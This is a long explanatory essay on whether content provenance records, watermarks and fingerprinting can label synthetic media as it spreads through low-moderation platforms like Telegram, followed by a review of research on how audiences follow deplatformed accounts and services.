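# Can content provenance and watermarking work when content spreads through low-moderation platforms?

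## How a file's origin is recorded, carried and shown

Content provenance is a record of where a digital file came from and how it has changed since. Long before generative AI, cameras saved the date, the camera model and sometimes the place in their photographs, but these notes are unsigned and anyone can edit them. Interest in a more secure record grew as synthetic media (images, video, audio or text that AI has made or substantially altered) became harder to tell from the real thing. In 2021 a group of technology and media companies launched the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) to write a common standard for signed records. C2PA (2025) describes itself as a joint effort of more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals. Google, OpenAI and others also hide signals in what their tools generate, and social networks label some posts with notices such as "AI-generated".

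Many of the services people use to share files take no part in recording, carrying or showing a file's origin, and some of them remove very little of what their users post. People disagree about whether marks can still do any good on these services.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a photorealistic image of a railway station on fire and posts it to a Telegram channel, a feed in which one account broadcasts to its subscribers. A subscriber then posts a screenshot of it to a large social network, where viewers don't know where the picture came from. They will learn that it is synthetic only if the tool that made it marks it, the platforms along the way leave the mark intact, something reads the mark, and someone tells the viewers. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance of failure adds up. If each step worked four times in five when the earlier ones had worked, only about 41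 percent of such pictures would reach viewers with a notice.

### The tool marks the file

OpenAI puts two marks in the images that ChatGPT generates, a manifest and a watermark.

A manifest is a signed block of provenance data attached to a file under the C2PA standard. The public name for these records is Content Credentials. The coalition's technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, builds a manifest out of a few parts. Assertions are single statements about the file, such as which tool made it or what edits someone has applied. Two assertions are compulsory: a list of actions ("created", "edited", "published") and a hash. A hash is a short string that a program computes from the file's data. Change one pixel and the string comes out different, so the hash ties the manifest to this exact file. The tool then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private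 key that only the signer holds. A certificate identifies the signer, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities whose certificates count. (Web browsers check the identity of websites with the same kind of certificate.)

To check a manifest, software recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the stored one, tests the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list. If these checks succeed for the station picture, the viewer knows that OpenAI signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but has learned nothing about the station itself. C2PA says that its standard covers only whether provenance data is well formed, untampered and signed by someone on a known list, not whether the data is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, adds that trust in the content then depends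 on how far the viewer trusts the signer. A photographer can stage a scene and sign the result with a working camera. The station picture's manifest also stays valid if a caption presents the fire as last night's news, because the caption is not part of the file.

A watermark, as used here, is a signal hidden in the pixels, sound or wording itself. OpenAI uses SynthID, Google's watermark, for images and audio. The encoder makes slight changes that people do not notice, and a matching decoder looks for the pattern. OpenAI's text watermark, which it applies to ChatGPT's output in the European Union, uses a secret key to nudge the model's random choice between possible words. A watermark holds much less information than a manifest, often just an identifying number or the fact that a certain company's tool processed the file. A visible watermark, such as a logo in the corner, is a separate method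 that needs no decoder but is easy to remove or forge.

Fingerprinting requires no change to the file. A program computes a short code, or fingerprint, from the file and compares it with a database of known files. Online safety teams already use this method to find known illegal images. A fingerprint resembles the hash in a manifest, but the program computes it from a coarse version of the picture, so a slightly altered copy gives the same code or nearly the same. The method works only if someone has already entered the original in the database.

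### The platforms keep the mark

Whether Telegram alters the station picture depends on how the sender attaches it. WITNESS (2022), a human rights group, explains in a guide to using Telegram material as evidence that the app compresses a photo sent in the ordinary way. If the sender attaches it as a "File", the recipient gets the original. Bellingcat's *How to Archive Telegram Content to Document Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) confirms that an image sent this way keeps all its original metadata, the data stored alongside the picture. A manifest is metadata, so it should arrive intact by this route without any support from Telegram.

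A file usually loses its metadata when someone uploads it to a platform, because the platform re-encodes it. Magnet Forensics, which sells forensic software, explains in *Getting to the source* that the platform takes the pixel values from the upload and builds a new file at a size and quality that suit its servers. The platform doesn't write the old metadata into the new file. YouTube, for example, makes one new version of a video for storage and another for streaming, then discards the upload. Most large platforms re-encode nearly everything.

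A screenshot also removes the manifest, even if the sender used the "File" option, because the phone saves a new image of whatever is on the screen. The watermark has a better chance of surviving because it is in the pixels, which the screenshot copies. OpenAI says that SynthID can withstand light edits and screenshots, although heavy cropping or compression can make it undetectable. Software can compute a new fingerprint from the screenshot, and it should be close to the original's unless the picture has changed a great deal.

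All of this can happen without bad intent, but someone who wants to deceive can also easily strip the metadata before posting. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) treats this as a fundamental weakness of the C2PA approach.

To make a lost manifest recoverable, the standard lets a tool store a copy in an online repository, where software can later find it by searching with the picture's watermark or fingerprint. C2PA calls a record with this backup a Durable Content Credential. The backup is optional and helps only if somebody runs the search. Because fingerprint matches are approximate, C2PA recommends that a person review the results of a fingerprint search.

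### Something reads it

The large social network now holds a screenshot of a Telegram post. If its software looks only for manifests, it will find none. To find out more, the network would need a SynthID decoder or a fingerprint database that already contains the picture. Decoders are not always easy to get. Young and colleagues distinguish three kinds of watermark: those that only a company's own staff can read, those that the company licenses to selected parties such as journalists or platforms, and those that anyone can test. A public decoder also helps attackers, who can keep altering a picture until the decoder no longer detects the mark.

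Viewers can also check a file for marks of its origin themselves, which is called a reader-side check. OpenAI runs a public web page where anyone can upload an image and have software look for OpenAI's manifest and watermark. If the page finds a mark, an OpenAI tool very probably processed the image, though the mark does not show how much the tool changed. If the page finds nothing, we can conclude little about the image's origin, because it may come from another company's tool or from an OpenAI product that doesn't add marks, or it may have lost its marks before it reached the viewer.

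If viewers treated a missing manifest as suspicious, there would be less reason to strip one, but *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that this would work only if genuine pictures also carried manifests, across a wide range of sites that preserve and read them. Adoption is still far below that level. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly survey by the body that sets metadata standards for news photographs, examined 7,350 images on news sites in its November run and found C2PA data in 0.54 percent of them, or about 40 pictures. Treating missing manifests as suspicious would therefore make almost every genuine news photograph on the web suspect. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* also warns that the absence of C2PA data can lower the trust that systems built on the standard assign to a file.

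### Someone tells the viewer

*AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) defines a label as a visible notice that AI generated or materially altered an ad or post. OpenAI says that its manifests and watermarks, which only software can read, do not replace such a label.

Someone has to decide which signals in a file warrant a label. Meta ran into this problem when it labelled Instagram posts "Made with AI". According to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026), photographers found the label on pictures they had barely edited, in some cases only cropped in Photoshop, and Meta changed the wording to "AI Info".

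A platform can also ask the person posting to label AI content, instead of relying on marks in the file. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in December that Instagram was giving creators more responsibility for labeling their own AI images and videos. WhatsApp has been developing a label for channel administrators to apply, according to Digital Trends' *WhatsApp is making it easier for channel admins to label AI-generated posts*. Re-encoding a file doesn't affect these labels because they are separate from it. However, they depend on the poster's honesty, and in the station example the poster may not know where the picture came from.

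A label is part of the platform's page rather than the picture, so a screenshot includes it only if it is in the frame. A re-encoded copy posted elsewhere starts without a label.

### Moderating little and not reading marks

A low-moderation platform removes or restricts little content, while a participating platform has committed to reading provenance signals and showing labels. A platform can be either, both or neither, and there are examples of each, though the two traits are often confused.

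LinkedIn moderates content and also reads provenance data. In a March 2026 audit by Indicator, a publication that studies online deception, LinkedIn correctly labelled all the test images and videos from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's summary. Instagram also enforces many content rules, but in the same audit it seemed to ignore C2PA manifests and look only for a plain, unsigned metadata tag of the kind Meta's own AI tool writes. The station picture could therefore have appeared on Instagram without a label, even if it was posted straight from ChatGPT with its manifest intact.

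Although X removes comparatively little content, it announced in March 2026, during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, that users who posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without disclosing it would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* quotes the company's head of product as saying that metadata from AI tools would be one way of finding them. Indicator's *X and Trump admin decide fact-checking is good, actually* treated the policy as unusual, remarking that X had "behaved like a normal platform". X may not read provenance marks consistently, however. In a test by Roboin, a small technology blog, the "Made with AI" label did not match whether uploaded images contained C2PA data (*Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?*, 2026). By November, X was testing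 an automated way to detect and tag AI posts, according to Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026).

There is no public sign that Telegram reads manifests or watermarks, and WITNESS notes that the platform is reluctant to moderate or remove content.

The distinction matters because a platform that objects to removing posts might still agree to show where they came from. X is the closest thing to a test of this.

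### Four harms

How much a missing label matters depends on what the picture is for, and four harms come up again and again.

One danger of fake media is sexual images made without consent. PetaPixel was among the first to report that people were using Grok, the chatbot built into X, to "undress" women in photographs. Another danger is fraud, in which a criminal imitates the face or voice of a relative, an employer or a celebrity to get money. In a security analysis of C2PA, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) list fraud, attacks on reputations and the manipulation of elections among the dangers of fake images.

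The category of political and wartime deception covers both elections and war, and it would include the burning station if someone passed it off as the result of an air strike.

The last harm is that people dismiss real evidence as fake. Marks can reduce this harm or make it worse. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, in which someone manipulates the signals so that authentic media looks synthetic. Forging a watermark is one method, but it may be simpler to put a genuine photograph through ChatGPT for a trivial edit and then point to OpenAI's mark to discredit it. The mark shows that the company's tool processed the picture, but not how little the tool changed it.

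## Four views of what marking can achieve

People who understand these mechanisms well still disagree about what to use them for. Some want to label as much synthetic media as possible, and others think labels will miss the cases that matter. A third group would rather certify genuine pictures, and a fourth would use watermarks to estimate how much synthetic material is in circulation. The groups overlap. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, for example, but some of its researchers now put more weight on certifying real footage.

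### Cover the companies most people use

The companies behind the best-known AI generators tend to think that marks will work if enough of the industry joins in. They argue that a few companies run the generators most people use, and a few feeds, browsers and phones show people most of what they see. If the companies behind these products mark files, preserve the marks and read them, most synthetic media will carry a mark and most viewers will be able to learn of it, even if some forums and messaging apps don't take part. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* otherwise takes a different view, but it agrees that persuading just a few major providers would put watermarks on a significant fraction of all synthetic content.

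C2PA describes its goal as "global, opt-in" adoption across many applications and devices. No company has to join, so the coalition needs each new member to make membership more attractive to the next. There has been some progress. Goldman (2025), in *Big Tech's C2PA Content Credentials standard for fighting deepfakes*, reported that Google's Pixel 10 phones would support the standard, and listed Adobe, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta among its other backers. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the same approach, reports more than 6,000 members in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* and argues that only an open specification could have solved the problem.

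Membership is a weak measure of coverage, though. Meta backs the standard, yet its Instagram seemed to ignore C2PA manifests in Indicator's audit.

OpenAI makes the case at most length in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The company began attaching Content Credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 model in 2024 and joined C2PA's steering committee. It added Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July. It reasons that Content Credentials and SynthID make up for each other's weaknesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*, OpenAI was the first major Google rival to put SynthID in its own output. That could matter a good deal for coverage, because a platform is more likely to look for a watermark that several large companies share than to run a separate decoder for each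 of them.

OpenAI accepts that a provenance record is of little use if it does not last beyond the first platform where the file appears. At launch, the company's checking page also covered only OpenAI's own content. On a platform that doesn't check for provenance records or watermarks, the scheme therefore depends on a watermark and a viewer curious enough to check for it.

The Next Web adds that OpenAI's measures can keep the company from contributing to the problem but will do nothing about images from tools made by less scrupulous companies. Supporters would probably reply that this is a reason to recruit more companies. They can accept a low-moderation platform that never joins, as long as most people spend most of their time elsewhere.

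### Marks miss what does the harm

Critics reply that a scheme can mark most synthetic content and still miss most of the harmful content. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI generators that add a watermark or manifest produce 900 of every 1,000 synthetic images. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 come from people who want to deceive, and that 15 of those 20 are made with generators that add no mark. The scheme then covers 90 percent of the images but only 25 percent of the deceptive ones. A gap like this will appear whenever people who mean harm choose generators that add no mark.

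The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* lists the ways to get around marking: remove the mark, forge one, or use an open-weight model (an AI model whose files anyone can download, run and alter) that adds none. Whoever made the picture of the burning station could have produced it on a home computer, without involving OpenAI or any other company. The Council reports that developers can now train a watermark into an open text model, and that the watermark survives some editing of the text. But it says C2PA "is not intended to solve the problem of online disinformation, and it won't."

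Experts whom the Wilson Center interviewed similarly distinguished between casual and determined users. They agreed that developers can make watermarks hard, but not impossible, to remove. Some thought that an ordinary person might struggle to remove one but that a motivated person would not be deterred, and a simple web search turns up instructions.

The history of similar techniques gives another reason for doubt. In October 2023 a White House executive order promoted watermarking as a safeguard for AI output. A few months later, RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) pointed out that people had long proposed similar techniques for tracking digital content and managing copyright, but practical obstacles had prevented wide adoption. That record looks a little less discouraging now that OpenAI and Google share a watermark. But both companies make generators, and the obstacles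 on low-moderation platforms arise later, when someone has to preserve the watermark and read it.

A second criticism is that labelling only some synthetic pictures can do harm. Once viewers get used to seeing labels on synthetic pictures, they may assume that a picture without one is real. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* warns of this effect on social media when a platform flags only the cases it is surest of. If so, every improvement in labelling also makes the fakes that escape it a little more believable. Golaszewski and colleagues, whose security analysis found that the C2PA specifications fall short of their goals, conclude that relying on the standard too early may mislead users, platforms and policymakers.

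Labels can also mislead about the content they do cover. In August 2026 Masnick, of the blog Techdirt, criticised the text watermark introduced by the AI company Anthropic. He objected that a notice as crude as "some AI was used on this" groups people writing in a second language, and some disabled people, with those who use AI to deceive. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) make a milder case to the television industry in *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem*. They accept that provenance improves transparency and accountability, but argue that people still have to decide what to believe.

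One recent episode counts against the strongest version of this view. In early July 2026 a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support went viral. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) report in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* that it carried an invisible watermark and that detection tools eventually caught it. Someone had made the fake with a tool that marks its output, and the watermark was still there after the picture spread. This is only one case, and we don't know how many similar fakes carry no mark. The detection also came after the picture had gone viral, roughly as the critics would expect.

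Most of these critics do not want to abolish marking. The Council on Foreign Relations says C2PA has many valuable applications, and Golaszewski and colleagues still call it a promising idea. Their concession about platforms that take no part is the opposite of OpenAI's. They can grant that a watermark will follow a careless person's fake onto Telegram or anywhere else. For everything else on such a platform, they mainly advise reading nothing into a missing label.

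### Mark what is real

A few days after the fake appeared, McConnell's office released a genuine photograph to end the speculation. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that some forensic tools found no trace of AI in it and others gave a low probability that AI had made it, but none could prove it was real. A watermark decoder would not help, because a genuine photograph has no AI watermark to find.

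This leads to the proposal to mark real media instead. Its best-known advocate is Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. He expects AI imagery to overtake the rest, and wrote at the end of 2025 that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", according to Engadget's *Instagram chief*. By "fingerprint" he seems to mean any way of vouching for a file at its source, rather than the database search the term usually refers to. According to The Decoder's *Instagram CEO argues humans must override their instinct to trust*, his reason is that authenticity is becoming "infinitely reproducible", so looking real will no longer count for much.

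Young and colleagues at Microsoft reached a similar position by a more technical route. They write that a priority must be "certifying reality itself", and expect attention to shift back from spotting synthetic content to validating authentic content. They still want AI output marked, and ask for reliable provenance on both kinds of content. One of them, Paquin, had already argued in *Where Are You From* (2025) that "AI or not" is a poor question to start from, since ordinary editing tools now contain AI. Paquin would rather ask where a file came from, who made it, how, and what has happened to it since.

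The main advantage of signing real footage is that it needs cooperation only from people who want to be believed, whereas labelling fakes needs some cooperation, or at least carelessness, from the faker. Some of the experts at the Wilson Center thought signing more effective for that reason. If viewers came to expect credentials on real pictures, a faker would have to forge a signature, which is much harder than deleting metadata.

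Under the C2PA standard, a camera can sign each picture with a private key as it takes it. Editing software then adds a signed record of each change, and the publisher signs the version it releases. A reader's software can trace these signatures back to the camera. Devices that already support the standard include the Leica M11-P, the Nikon Z6 III and the Pixel 10.

Governments have taken up a version of the idea for their own publications and those of other organisations. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations*, written jointly with its British counterpart, presents provenance as a way for an organisation to keep a verifiable record of what it has put online. In Japan, Nobuyoshi Kodera's article on AI disinformation in Ukraine, *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (2026), describes a reversal in C2PA's role. People had hoped that it would expose fakes, but the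 wartime experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster now makes it look more useful for proving that real footage is real.

The supporters concede several weaknesses, starting with the camera. Young and colleagues say that an ordinary offline camera cannot give high-confidence results. A key is only as safe as the device that holds it, which its owner controls. Young and colleagues want manufacturers to put the key in a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that the rest of the device cannot tamper with. Recent versions of the standard grade signing certificates by how secure the device is.

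Newsrooms have practical trouble too. Schellmann and Kshirsagar describe a workshop where an engineer at one North American news organisation said that its photo-import software stripped the manifests until the vendor fixed it, and that its publishing system then removed them. Another organisation declined to join because it regarded its brand as its credential and feared that a second one would weaken it.

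The most awkward concession is that editors deliberately send some photographers into hostile places with cameras that do not support the standard, because a manifest might help someone track them. As a result, Schellmann and Kshirsagar write, "the most dangerous reporting arrives looking the least verified". Young and colleagues recognise the wider risk that viewers will dismiss legitimate pictures that lack provenance, and recommend more research on display and better media literacy. Those remedies seem modest for a problem that grows as signing becomes more common.

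When a platform takes no part, losing a camera's signature may make viewers doubt something true, whereas losing an AI mark may make them believe something false. Suppose the station really did burn, and a news agency's signed photograph of the fire reaches Telegram as an ordinary compressed photo. The manifest is gone, and the picture looks no more trustworthy than the fake. The agency still has the signed original and can show it to anyone who asks, so the proof doesn't depend on Telegram. But this helps only people who already have doubts and go looking, and a subscriber who believes the fake gets no warning.

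Mosseri has called for "credibility signals" and industry-wide verification. om.co's *Who Decides What's Real in the Age of AI* (2026) objects that this would leave Instagram judging what is real, whether or not the company wants that role. On a low-moderation platform the worry is nearly the reverse, since the operator may not want to judge anything.

### Measure how much is synthetic

*From Forensics to Ecosystems*, by Daniel Susser, John Thickstun and Gili Vidan of Cornell University, proposes no longer trying to judge individual files for most purposes. The three compare watermarking to wastewater testing, which lets epidemiologists track a disease in a town without testing each resident. Researchers could likewise use watermarks to estimate how much of a platform's content is synthetic without a reliable verdict on any one post.

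The idea works because a watermark decoder gives a statistical answer. It reports a p-value, the probability of finding so strong a signal in content that has no watermark. Text is the hardest case, since a writer has only so many natural ways to finish a sentence and the watermark has little room to hide. Suppose a university runs a decoder on 100,000 essays and flags every essay with a p-value below 0.05. By design, the decoder will wrongly flag 5 percent of the unmarked essays. Suppose it also catches 45 percent of the marked ones. If a share *s* of the essays is marked, the share that it flags is

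0.05 × (1 − *s*) + 0.45 × *s* = 0.05 + 0.4*s*.

If the decoder flags 9,000 essays, or 9 percent, then *s* is 10 percent. Of the flagged essays, 4,500 are marked and 4,500 are not, so an accusation based on a flag alone would be wrong half the time. Even so, sampling error would rarely move the estimate for the whole university by more than half a percentage point. The example is invented, but it shows how a signal that is nearly useless for judging one person can still give an accurate estimate for a large group.

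Susser, Thickstun and Vidan also think that using watermarks to measure the total amount of synthetic music would meet less resistance. A musician has a reason to scrub a watermark if a streaming service will remove the song or stop paying for it, and much less reason if the service only counts synthetic songs. AI companies may fight harder against labels on individual files than against publishing totals. The service could report how much of each genre is synthetic, and listeners, advertisers and distributors could decide how to respond. They suggest that even an imperfect watermark makes evasion somewhat harder, because removing one mark is easy but removing them at scale is laborious.

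They acknowledge that the count leaves out content from people who run their own models, from small providers that add no watermark, and from anyone who has removed the mark. In the essay example, if only half of the AI-written essays came from marking tools, the true share would be 20 percent, and no one could tell from the sample. The authors expect unmarked material to be small next to the output of the major providers. That may hold for music or student essays, but it is less obvious for a Telegram channel devoted to fake war footage, where a falling count could mean that the owner had switched to a tool that adds no watermark.

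Platforms that don't take part raise another difficulty, because researchers need a representative sample of their content. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* concludes that the method suits hosts that want to know the answer, such as universities and some streaming services. Low-moderation platforms may not want to know. This may be less of an obstacle for public channels, because outsiders can collect their content without asking the operator. OpenAI now lets developers run its checks from their own software through an API, so a research group could test files in bulk. These tests would still miss private groups and any file whose watermark the platform's compression had destroyed.

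The paper also warns that policymakers might adopt watermarks as an easy way to appear to act, and do nothing more. Knowing how much synthetic content is circulating does not determine what to do about it. It also does not help the subscriber looking at the burning station, except perhaps by making them a little more cautious in general.

### What would settle the disagreement

Much of this dispute depends on facts that researchers can investigate. Relying on the main companies makes sense only if most of the audience stays with them. When a large platform bans a popular account, some of its followers go elsewhere, and the more who leave, the bigger the gap left by platforms that don't participate. It also matters whether the content stays on those platforms. A large network gets another chance to label a fake that starts on Telegram and comes back as a screenshot, but not one that circulates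 only in closed groups.

That second chance helps only if the mark survives as the content spreads and the network or the viewer can read it. This matters for all four views. For example, people who want to sign real footage need the signatures to survive, or at least a way to trace the footage back to the original, while anyone using watermarks for counting needs to know how many compression destroys.

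The critics' case depends most on how much harmful content is marked when it is made. That share may differ a lot between political hoaxes, cloned voices and sexual images made from classmates' photographs. If most harmful fakes come from popular tools, as the McConnell one apparently did, then marking the output of those tools is more worthwhile than the critics allow.

Marking's usefulness also depends on how viewers respond. A label that changes nobody's mind has little value, however reliably it appears. A missing label could leave people worse off than having no scheme if it makes them trust a fake or doubt a real photograph.

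All four groups admit that some companies will not take part if marking is voluntary. How much that matters depends partly on whether the law can compel them to, and whether it can reach a platform based abroad or a model that anyone can download.

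## How much of an audience follows a banned account

The best evidence on whether audiences stay with large platforms comes from deplatforming, the removal of an account, a group or a whole service from a platform or from its hosting. Bans probably cause more migration than labelling would, because losing a favourite account is a stronger reason to go elsewhere than seeing a label on a picture.

Banned users often open accounts on other platforms. *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate by Ali and colleagues that 59 percent of suspended Twitter accounts and 76 percent of suspended Reddit accounts had opened accounts on Gab, a lightly moderated network popular with the far right. Audiences seem much less likely to move. Britain First, a British far-right group, had 1.8 million followers on Facebook before Facebook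 removed it in March 2018, and Nouri and colleagues later found only 12,000 on Gab, or 0.7 percent of that number. The comparison is crude because follower counts include people who stopped paying attention long ago, and some of the group's followers went to Telegram. Better studies track what audiences did before and after a ban.

### Bans on people and groups

The broadest of these, *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024), covers 101 influencers, including politicians, broadcasters and internet personalities. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues collected reports of bans from Reddit posts and confirmed each one from other sources, identifying 165 bans by YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter between January 2016 and September 2021. They measured how often people searched for each influencer on Google and opened the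 person's Wikipedia page, rather than counting followers on any one platform. These figures should reflect public interest wherever the influencer goes next.

To separate the effect of a ban from changes that would have happened anyway, the team used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, the difference between their changes is the effect of the event. Here the comparison group was influencers whom platforms banned later. Suppose searches for a banned influencer fall to 40 percent of their old level over a year, while searches for the comparison group fall to 80 percent. The estimate is that the ban halved searches, because 40 is half of 80.

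Attention jumped in the month of the ban and then declined. After 12 months, Google searches were 63 percent lower than they would have been without the ban (95 percent confidence interval: 46 to 75 percent). Wikipedia views were 43 percent lower (24 to 57 percent).

A scandal often comes just before a ban and draws attention of its own. The authors argue that this can only hide part of the ban's effect, so the true fall in attention is at least as large as their estimate. That seems right about the scandal, but the comparison group could bias the estimate the other way. Everyone in it was also banned later, and if some of them were becoming more notorious over the year, the method would exaggerate the fall. Attention to the two groups moved in parallel until about a month before the bans, which makes a large error less likely.

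The best-known third of the influencers lost proportionally more attention than the rest, as did those banned for misinformation or manipulation. The effects of temporary and permanent bans did not differ detectably, and the paper's main advice to platforms is based on this result. The estimate seems too imprecise to support that advice. For Google searches, the confidence interval for attention after a temporary ban, relative to a permanent one, runs from 46 percent less to 135 percent more.

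Searches and Wikipedia visits capture curious people who never like or comment. They probably miss much of the most loyal audience, because fans who have joined an influencer's Telegram channel don't need to look up the name. The data end in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter and began to reinstate suspended accounts, so we can't tell whether attention to those accounts recovered after they returned.

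Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, used Facebook's internal data to study how different parts of an audience responded on six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Both researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. They sampled a tenth of each organisation's audience, 26,359 people in all. The audience included anyone who had seen more than four of the removed members' posts in the previous month, or had interacted with those members directly. Because Facebook carried out the removals at different times, audiences whose organisation was still in place could serve as the comparison group. The main data covered 44 days, and a second dataset with extra comparison users covered 73.

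After a removal, audience members saw on average nearly half a hateful post fewer per day, down about a tenth from 4.9. Some of that fall occurred because the removed members could no longer post, but exposure still fell when their content was excluded. The most exposed quarter of the audience at first viewed and posted more hateful material, but this backlash had reversed within two months.

Facebook's records cover what people viewed and posted there, but not what they did on other platforms. Thomas and Wahedi argue that the loyal quarter cannot have had somewhere else to follow the organisation straight away, or they would have become less active on Facebook. This doesn't follow, because someone can join a Telegram channel without using Facebook less.

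Twitter carried out a much larger purge after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It suspended President Donald Trump on 8 January and removed about 70,000 other accounts. McCabe and colleagues found in *Nature* in 2024 that the purge reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter. People who had followed the removed accounts also tended to share less misinformation afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* counts the paper among the evidence that bans can reduce harm even when the banned users move to other platforms. But the purge coincided with the riot and the end of Trump's presidency, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs, and we can't infer from a fall on Twitter what the same people read elsewhere.

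*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), a study of vaccine misinformation, examined a cluster of accounts around right-wing American leaders. After the purge, the odds of a post coming from this cluster fell to about a seventh of what earlier data predicted (odds ratio 0.14), though the decline later partly reversed. The purge had removed some of the cluster's accounts, including Trump's, so much of the fall may simply be their missing posts.

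*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) reports little evidence that people who stayed on Twitter after its January 6 purge migrated to other platforms. The study surveyed 2,061 Twitter users around the 2020 election and collected 2.9 million tweets, covering two years, from 1,778 of their accounts. It compared these users with similar accounts on Reddit, which had no purge of this kind. Before the purge, 16 of the Twitter accounts had shared links to Gab, Parler or BitChute, a lightly moderated video site. Afterwards 23 had, and only two did so more than ten times.

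The evidence from tweets is weaker than it looks. People who read Gab regularly may never link to it on Twitter, and those who left Twitter for Gab altogether would have stopped posting the tweets the researchers were collecting. By April 2022, 443 of the 1,778 accounts had gone quiet or disappeared, and nobody knows where their users went. Conservatives were less likely than others to remain active.

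Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2024), in *The impact of deplatforming the far right*, checked 11,198 YouTube channels over 22 months in 2018 and 2019 to see which ones YouTube had removed and why, then looked for the deplatformed far-right channels on BitChute. They concluded that BitChute could not make up for the reach these channels had lost. Buntain and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the work, note that some far-right commentators were exceptions and had built audiences on BitChute similar to their YouTube audiences.

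*Does Deplatforming Work?* (Klinenberg, 2024) comes closest to measuring how much of an audience follows a banned account. It uses differences in when YouTube removed 79 far-right creators to estimate the effects of a ban. A YouTube ban raised a creator's viewing on BitChute by 50 percent and weekly Bitcoin income by 30 percent. However, according to Klinenberg's earlier working paper, the extra BitChute viewing replaced only 5.9 percent of the viewing the creators had lost on YouTube.

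A creator's BitChute views can rise 50 percent and still replace only 5.9 percent of the views lost on YouTube, because the BitChute audience was so small to begin with. If a creator with 100,000 weekly views on YouTube and 11,800 on BitChute loses the YouTube views and gains 5,900 on BitChute, total views fall from 111,800 to 17,700. The 5.9 percent figure leaves out views on Telegram, on the creators' own websites and on copies that fans upload to YouTube, so the share of the audience that follows is probably higher.

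Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) found in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* that bans do less to break up communities built around conspiracy theories than other communities. In earlier research reviewed in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' influencer study, for example, followers of QAnon, a conspiracy movement, proved more resilient than a Reddit group devoted to mocking fat people.

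Talk about moving to another platform is a poor guide to how many people move. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) looked at Voat, a Reddit-like site, around the time Reddit acted against several of its communities. Talk of migration on Voat, activity there and the wider reaction to Reddit's policies did not rise and fall together. The researchers couldn't match accounts across the two sites, so they do not claim to know how many people moved.

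An audience doesn't necessarily come straight back when a platform lifts a ban. Pisharody, Norton and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in YouTube's Content Moderation Policy Had Little Detectable Impact*, studied what happened when YouTube began to allow election denial again. Using data from YouTube, Facebook, Google and conspiracy groups on Telegram, they found no sign that the supply of such content or the demand for it rose in the short term. They suggest that the earlier ban had already pushed the content to the margins, in which case a ban's effect can outlast it, at least for a while.

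### Moves between services

Closing a whole service had a very different result. Parler, a social network associated with conspiracy theorists and the far right, had about 2.3 million daily users when Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021. It returned on another host on 25 February.

Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, tracked what Americans did while Parler was offline. They used two panels from the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it track their computers or phones, and weighted the data to represent US users. The panels had 76,677 members on desktop computers and 36,028 on phones. Other services such as Gab and Rumble grew so much that total use of lightly moderated services was higher than before the shutdown.

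Some of that growth could have come from newcomers drawn by the riot. To isolate the effect on Parler's own users, the team used difference-in-differences to compare 344 panel members who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar members who had spent that long on other fringe services but not on Parler. A person's chance of visiting Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on desktop and 17.6 points on mobile. The chance of visiting other fringe services rose by 10.9 points on desktop and 15.9 points on mobile. Across all fringe services, including Parler, the net effect was small and not statistically significant.

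The panels fill several gaps in the research on bans by recording visits from people who never post, covering phones, and counting Telegram among the fringe services. But they do not show what people read or watched, including in private Telegram channels. Former Parler users may have found the same personalities on Gab or quite different ones. The shutdown also lasted only about six weeks, at a time of unusual political excitement. The authors caution that bans on individuals or groups may have different effects.

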